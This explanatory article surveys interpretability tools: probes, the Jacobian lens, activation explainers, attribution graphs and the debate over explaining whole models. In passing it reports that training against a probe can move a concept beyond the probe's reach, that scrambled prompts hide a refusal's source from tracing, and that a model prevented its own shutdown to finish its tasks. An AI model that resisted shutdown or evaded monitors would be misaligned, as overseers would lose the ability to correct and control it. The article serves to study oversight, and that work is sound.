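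A probe also depends on the examples used to train it. If they all concern cats as pets, it may miss cats in biology or in metaphors. This problem is more serious for a concept like dishonesty, which can take many forms and may not have a single direction in the model's activity. A probe can detect only a concept that someone thought to look for.

Penalising a model during training whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept can backfire, as Astral Codex Ten explains. If the concept helps the model earn reward, training may move it to another direction that the probe doesn't cover. The model would then still use the concept, but the developer could no longer detect it.

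### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, checks the activations against every token in the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to choose a concept first. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which converts the running list from a middle layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens works fairly well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, which represent information differently.

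The J-lens corrects for that difference. Imagine changing one number in the running list at a middle layer by a tiny amount. The change spreads through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final list, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all these effects, with every number in the middle list set against every number in the final list. A single Jacobian reflects the peculiarities of one prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix for each layer:

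Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for all later or equal positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final step:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here "norm" rescales the list, W_U turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The method takes fairly little compute. Nanda reports in a commentary that ten prompts of 128 tokens each seem to be enough.

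The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, though the model output only "8". The researchers then swapped how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, changing nothing else, and the model answered "6".

This swap is much better evidence than a readout alone, because it shows that the model used the representation. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then worked out the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only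 because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

Swaps fail fairly often when the same concept is used in different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 types of question, and 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer. Doubling the swap strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because its representation of them doesn't match the lens's directions.

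### How much of the activity it covers

Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the activations that someone could build from a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It seems to matter far more than that figure suggests. In a further test with 90 prompts, the researchers built a representation of each hidden step without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. They then swapped each part separately:

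| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space (about 10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space values held fixed | 6% |

Even the part outside the J-space had its effect mostly through the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, adds that when the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. The model could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage.

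The J-lens leaves a lot unexplained. For example, when a model continued a text and broke its lines at the right width, it had to keep track of the number of characters, but that number appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked for it. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but kept writing in fluent Spanish. An overseer can't assume that whatever worries her will show up in the readout.

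The readout also covers only concepts that match a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, it is mostly noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, describes the readout as an expectation over the model's anticipated outputs. Some of the words in the readout are concepts that matter to the task, and others are just tokens that will soon appear in the text. Nanda expects many false positives and thinks the lens will be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also points out that it shows the values a model is working with but shows little about how the model computes them.

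Nanda independently replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. This is valuable because Anthropic did the original work on its own models. The evidence was weaker on some prompts, where swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step. A simpler explanation remains possible in those cases.

### Is it a workspace?

The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper refers to global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a small workspace that all of them can read. The researchers argue that the J-space serves a similar function. They don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

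Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences between the model and the brain. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, and either completely or not at all. Dehaene and colleagues think this has yet to be fully demonstrated in the model. Human working memory holds about three or four items, while the J-space holds about 25 words, though later analysis suggested that these words make up only about six distinct ideas. The brain also sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer largely lacks within a single pass. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness judge the case for a workspace "not conclusive". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the question as "Debated".

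For oversight, it matters more whether the J-space records how its concepts relate. If the lens shows "user", "agent", "delete" and "permission", the user may have given the agent permission to delete something, or the agent may be about to delete it without permission. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space tracks roles, meaning who did what to whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested this by intervening on the J-space and found no causal evidence that models use it to assign roles. On two of the three models, the interventions did change what the model wrote about roles, but apparently not how it worked them out. If this result holds up, people will need other evidence to tell from a list of words what the model is doing.

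### Models that describe activations

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in sentences, which could in principle express those relations. Alexander Pan and colleagues developed an early version in *LatentQA* (2024). They gave a model prompts containing an instruction, such as to adopt a certain persona, and saved its activations. They then inserted these activations into a second model and trained it on many questions, with known answers, about the first model's instructions or likely behaviour. After training, the second model could answer new questions about new activations.

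*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, trained explainer models on more kinds of tasks. The models also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text from its activations, and to predict the words around the point where the activations came from. Predicting those words requires no human labels, so the training can use almost unlimited text.

Natural language autoencoders, which followed in 2026, work more like an SAE with sentences in place of the sparse code. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt version is close to the original. This removes the need for known answers. But a description can contain enough correct information to rebuild most of the activation and still include false details.

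The second model usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Barez and colleagues report that this tends to work better than starting from a different model, perhaps because the copy already represents information in the same way. Some researchers suggest that a model also has privileged access to its own computation, which training can bring out. The evidence for this is mixed. Models can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but in one 2026 study they were no better at predicting a setting that controls the randomness of their own output than at predicting it for other models.

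To check an explainer's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can hide an instruction in a prompt, or train a model to keep a word secret, and then see whether the explainer reveals it. Success on these tests is encouraging, but people would mostly use explainers where nobody knows the answer, and an explainer may be less accurate on activations unlike the ones it was trained on.

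An explainer can also invent an answer. It is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and it will usually produce a fluent response whether or not the activations contain the information. Suppose an auditor asks why a model changed a test file. The explainer could answer "to make the failing test pass" without using the activations, because the wording of the question and general knowledge of how programmers behave may be enough to guess it.

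This has undermined some of the published tests. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that a system could solve standard benchmarks for these explainers without access to the target model's internals. A fair test therefore has to compare the explainer with a model that sees only the text. Karvonen and others made that comparison in another 2026 study, on the practical task of predicting how a model would behave if its situation were different. AI agents with activation-reading tools, including activation oracles, did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

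The explainers may still read some real information from the activations, since a secret that never appears in the transcript can't have come from it. But these results mean that an auditor should check a striking answer in another way. She could replace the activations with ones from an unrelated text and ask the same question. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question.

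## How are the steps of a model's computation traced?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a dictionary of features shows "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" all active as it answers "Austin". The model may have computed the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, with "Texas" active only because texts about Dallas tend to mention it. The list of features is the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers look for circuits, tracing which features cause others to activate.

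One of the best-understood circuits is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, it can continue "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, units that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an early layer, one head records on each token what the previous token was, so "Sally" is marked as following "Aunt". In a later layer, a second head, working at the final "Aunt", finds the earlier token marked this way and copies it forward, which makes "Sally" the likely next word. Sawant and Krejčí divide such a head into a query-key circuit, which determines where to look, and an output-value circuit, which determines what to copy.

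Unlike a list of features, this account lets researchers make predictions. The circuit should also work for a name that never appeared in training, and it should fail if someone disables the first head. But researchers found most of the early circuits by hand, and they had to guess a mechanism before they could test it.

### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that doesn't need an initial guess. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Both teams worked at Anthropic.

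They began by training a transcoder. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not the calculation that turns one set of activations into the next. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output from a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

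aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗ h′ₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here h′ₗ is the running list as it enters the MLP of layer *l*, aₗ contains the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of the MLP. JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the W and D matrices, using a loss with the same two parts as an SAE's. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

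Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the model actually repeats the step from layer to layer.

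Next, the researchers built what they call a replacement model by replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and leaving attention unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

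A replacement that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to the original, so the researchers made a corrected copy for each prompt they studied. At each layer and token, they added back whatever the transcoder had missed, as an "error node". They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy produces exactly the same output as the original, so the matching output isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Error nodes represent real activity that nobody can label. They also have no incoming connections, so a path traced back to one ends there.

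With attention frozen, along with some rescaling steps, each feature adds a fixed amount to another feature's input for every unit of its own strength. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is that contribution:

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

The source's strength on this prompt is aₛ. The weight wₛ→ₜ adds up all the routes from source to target that don't pass through another feature. The edges into a target add up to its total input, as in this example with invented numbers for a feature that makes the model say "Austin":

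| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Dallas" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.2 |

The total input is 2.8, of which "Texas" supplies 43% and "Dallas" 14%. But "Dallas" also has an indirect effect through "Texas". If "Dallas" supplied 60% of the input to "Texas", it would account for another 26% of the total indirectly, or about 40% altogether.

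The full diagram of these edges, called an attribution graph, can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, the researchers add up the influence along paths of every length, as in the example. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

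A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so people group related features by hand into "supernodes". This is necessary partly because the dictionaries divide concepts very finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also tried grouping features automatically, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

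The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The last step is to test it by intervening on the original model. The researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features. Both routes led to "say Austin" features and then to the answer. Direct edges also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph contained both the two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

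The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are consistent with two separate routes to "say Austin", one through "Texas" and one through "say a capital".

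For a stronger test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Like the swap of "spider" for "ant" with the J-lens, this shows that the model uses the intermediate step. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

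The tests are somewhat biased in the graph's favor. Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some of the predicted changes in other features also follow automatically from how the intervention works, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

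### Rhymes and sums

The same method gave evidence of planning in poetry. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Time reported that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they added features for a new word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features.

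In the addition case, Haiku calculated 36 + 59 along parallel routes. One produced an estimate near 92, another produced the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

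When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph showed no sign of that procedure.

A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in unrelated texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was about to write the year, which it could work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is decent evidence that the model reuses the mechanism in very different contexts. Someone reading a single graph could easily miss this reuse.

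Addition also shows that feature labels can be unreliable. The researchers at first thought, from text examples alone, that a feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They corrected the label by running every two-digit sum and seeing exactly when the feature was active. There is no such complete test for a feature that seems to represent "harmful request".

### How often it works

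Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a subjective judgement that they say is difficult to quantify. All the cases above come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The researchers say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. Anthropic estimated a few hours of work per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. The people who made these estimates had built the tools and practised using them, so a newcomer would probably need more time.

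Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, which is fairly good. In a separate test, they made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original model. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

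Error nodes can hide the whole computation. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a macro that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. This gap is worrying for oversight because people who want to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to write unusual prompts.

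The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can cause a behaviour. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something, such as a famous person's name, suppresses them. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin". Similarly, a coding agent might delete a file because a feature that normally prevents this did not activate. An investigator would have to think of a comparison that reveals that feature.

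Lindsey and colleagues see potential for using their method in safety audits but warn that it would very probably miss important computation. If it found no problem, they would treat this as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Why the model looked there

Circuit tracing in its original form can't explain the induction head. Given the sentence about Aunt Sally, the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that earlier word, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods explained this example better.

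The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to features on the option labelled B, which was 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

A possible solution uses the way a model calculates attention. Each head computes a query from the current token and a key from every earlier token, and multiplies them to get a score. If the query and key are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

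score = q · k = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ

For Aunt Sally, most of the score should come from one pair of features, "this word is Aunt" in the query and "the previous word was Aunt" in the key. Finding such a pair is difficult because 100 active features on each token give up to 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and the explanation may also be spread over several heads.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used interactions between features to explain attention patterns and added them to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few meaningful components in the queries and keys, and calculates how much of the attention score each one explains and how much remains unexplained. One of its examples is binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items belong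 together. Studying binding this way could eventually help show who did what to whom, which the J-lens has so far left open.

### Open models and lower costs

The original figures came from Anthropic's own models, whose weights are private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for models with public weights and a website for exploring the graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library. The paper's four authors include Lindsey and Ameisen, so the tool isn't independent of Anthropic, but anyone can now use it to check a claim.

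Other researchers have since applied the approach to new models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion weights, combines images and text. Human experts still had to derive the final circuit from each graph. *ADAG* (2026) returns to questions about state capitals, using Llama 3.1 8B, and repeats its analyses on the larger Qwen3 32B. ADAG has a language model summarise what each group of features responds to and promotes, which people previously did by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the work of grouping and labelling features.

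Training the transcoder takes a lot of computing, but researchers do it only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 210 hours for a model with two billion weights and about 3,844 hours for one with nine billion. The larger model is 4.5 times the size but needs about 18 times the computing, partly because the second estimate assumes more features and more training text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale. Researchers can also train a simpler transcoder for each layer, or build the graph from the model's own neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues expect both options to give useful results, but in their tests neurons were much harder to interpret.

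### From one token to a whole session

A standard attribution graph explains the choice of only one token, so the engineer's 2,000-line pull request would need about 20,000 graphs. At one to two hours each, that would take one person 10 to 20 working years. At the 2025 success rate, about three-quarters of the graphs would not give a satisfying explanation.

Tracing every token isn't worthwhile, since many are closing brackets or the second half of a variable name, so several groups have tried to choose or combine tokens. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses it to check that step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and condenses the results into a graph for each sentence, to find where the written reasoning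 doesn't match the internal computation.

*GraphGhost* (2025) combines the dependencies between tokens across a whole chain of reasoning. For 2 + 2 × 4, a graph of the final token covers only the last prediction, while the combined graph also includes the earlier multiplication. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the prompt's influence through the text the model has already generated. In its tests, this gave more faithful explanations than methods that treat each new token as depending only on the prompt. The method shows which text influenced which other text but leaves out the features in between. It could still be useful for a coding agent, because it might show which file or error message led to a particular line of code.

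Another approach, used in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), relies on features that describe a whole turn in a conversation. In a case study, a model first refused a user's requests and over 14 turns deteriorated into repetitive, meaningless output. Pruning reduced the attribution graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then picked out a path by hand, which led from features for AI safety, nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns, through a feature that detects adversarial prompts, to the meaningless output. When they instead combined features from individual tokens, the path went through features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON", a data format, which made no sense as an explanation.

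Averaging makes long conversations manageable, but it probably works better for broad changes in behaviour than for small faults. If an agent writes all 20,000 tokens in one turn, a faulty line of ten tokens makes up 0.05% of the average. To find out why the data loader shuffles records badly, the engineer would still have to suspect that line and trace a token in it. The graph would treat the agent's earlier text as fixed input, so if the agent had settled on the faulty design in a plan several thousand tokens earlier, she would have to find that passage and start a new graph there.

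## Could a whole large model be explained?

A complete explanation of a large model would cover every input, whereas an attribution graph covers only one. It would identify the parts the model computes with, describe how they interact, and let people predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tested. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. *Curve Detectors*, a related paper on image models, said that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to "completely reverse engineering" a network.

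Some researchers still pursue this goal, and their work is now called ambitious interpretability. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability aim for partial tools and judge each one by whether it helps with a concrete task.

### The ambitious case and the pragmatic case

The main argument for explaining a whole model is that if people understand only 90% of what it does, a problem such as deception could be in the other 10%. A search for deception also depends on a prior idea of what it looks like inside a model. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks deceptive behaviour probably has finer components that researchers will discover only by looking. He also argues, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, that each explained neuron narrows the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it, as in a crossword. Explaining the whole network might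 therefore be easier than explaining only the part that matters for safety. Cammarata calls the most optimistic version of this argument "highly speculative".

Neel Nanda once hoped for a complete account too, but in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said he no longer saw a path to one. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because competition will push companies to deploy human-level systems before researchers can overcome the technical barriers. Nanda doesn't expect any other safety method to give certainty either. He thinks a moderately reliable way to find deceptive models would be very valuable alongside other safeguards. In late 2025, his team at Google DeepMind set out this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

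People changed their minds partly because sparse autoencoders did worse than plain probes on DeepMind's own harmful-intent task. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, adds that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

Simple methods also solved problems that had seemed to need complicated ones. Nanda's team investigated why a model working through ten maths problems had prevented its own shutdown. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. The resistance fell to zero when the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and they ended the project without examining any activations.

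Nanda also gives an example of how easily an internal explanation can be wrong. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced the old fact, but later work suggested that it had added a new one strong enough to override it. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". A complete account of a large model would need an enormous number of such explanations, and each could be wrong in a similar way.

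The pragmatic approach depends on the choice of task, because a method can do well on a test task and still fail on the problem the task was supposed to represent. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. The success of the shutdown investigation also depended on the model reasoning in readable English, an advantage that Nanda warns developers could easily lose.

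The pragmatic case seems stronger for an engineer who has to decide this week whether to trust a model, because partial tools already exist. But those tools can't rule out a problem that nobody has thought to test for.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also compared AI to a bus that people can't slow down but can try to steer, a comparison that Goodfire's *Intentional Design* cites.

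Detecting most of a model's problems is a less ambitious aim than explaining the model completely, because people can detect a problem without knowing how the model produces it. A probe that finds a hidden trigger would count as detecting a problem. But it is hard to verify that most problems have been found, because nobody knows how many a model has.

In late 2026, published tools still fall well short of this aim. Probes find only what someone thought to look for, and attribution graphs often fail to give a satisfying explanation. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This can only be a rough judgement, as there is no agreed way to measure understanding. Chris Olah, a founder of the field who now works at Anthropic,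 has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

Developers might still meet the aim for problems they can name in advance. Unfamiliar problems are much harder, and current methods provide no estimate of how many they miss.

### What *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* proves

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a September 2026 paper by Ladner and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich, gives an algorithm that calculates a limit on how far an SAE or transcoder could differ from the part of the model it stands in for, and proves that the true difference never exceeds that limit. The paper doesn't prove that large models can't be explained, though its title suggests it does.

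This matters because researchers read the features of the stand-in and assume that the model is doing the same thing. They usually check the match on a sample of ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff wanted a guarantee for every activation in a region, such as the region around the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. For a transcoder TC in layer *l*, the guarantee has this form:

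|MLPₗ(h) − TCₗ(h)| ≤ δ, for every number in the output and every h in the region

For an SAE, h itself takes the place of MLPₗ(h). The smaller δ is, the more faithful the stand-in.

A region contains infinitely many activations, so the algorithm calculates with ranges instead of single values. If an activation lies between 1 and 2 and its weight is 3, the product lies between 3 and 6. The algorithm replaces each curved function with a straight line plus a margin of error wide enough to cover the curve. It does this for both the MLP and the transcoder, then bounds the difference between their outputs. The margins can make this bound, δ, larger than necessary, so Ladner and Althoff also searched for the largest actual difference they could find. The true worst case lies between that difference and δ.

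The proof covers one layer at a time and assumes that the region is a box, with a separate range for each activation. Ladner and Althoff hope to chain these guarantees by showing that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box they checked for the next. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, so they have no guarantee for a whole model, even a small one.

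Their experiments add evidence that the stand-ins are fragile. They paraphrased sentences for five open models, the largest with 2.6 billion weights, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The score is the number of features the two lists share, divided by the number of different features across both. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the score is 15 divided by 25, or 0.6. These are averages across layers for three of the models:

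| Model and stand-in | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |

At a score of 0.13, only four or five of the original 20 features remain. The results vary a lot between stand-ins, and GPT-2's SAE is by far the worst.

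The paper's most alarming example is probably less worrying than it looks. A request about how to "culture a sample" activated four features related to biology. Ladner and Althoff made all four disappear from the top eight, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. But Ladner and Althoff found the activations that did this by searching the space between the activations of paraphrases for the most damaging point, and that point may not correspond to any actual sentence.

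Rewording a sentence may also change the model's own computation. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word replacements, and in those cases a faithful stand-in should show different features. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and say that only a robust model should keep its features under such changes.

They also found that they could partly fix the problem. Retraining a GPT-2 SAE to limit its worst-case error cut the guaranteed bound by about 90%, and the SAE used fewer features at a time. Still, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive every change in the region. They attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

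So the paper leaves open whether better stand-ins, or more robust models, would allow a trustworthy account. It also has little bearing on methods that read the model directly. Even a perfectly faithful stand-in could be incomplete, because its dictionary might have no feature for an unsafe concept. For now, an auditor who bases a conclusion on a feature list should at least check whether the conclusion still holds when the input is paraphrased.

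### Cammarata and the cat-and-car neuron

One way to avoid the stand-in problem is to go back to studying the model's own neurons. The field largely gave up on this because so many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped discover such neurons and had accepted the usual explanation, superposition, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

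He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it accounts for more cases, including some where the neuron does not respond.

Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's design for neurons that are hard to interpret. When the team first studied the model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret when the model has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the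 smaller versions should have combined unrelated concepts instead.

Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still seem to have several meanings result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated patterns.

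Cammarata's most quoted figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines of the period.

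Several researchers object to that flexible definition. Nanda found the work interesting but thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The article also reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses AI agents to split a neuron's behaviour into distinct meanings, shows how much the method matters. A simplified version of NeuronScope produced about five meanings per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

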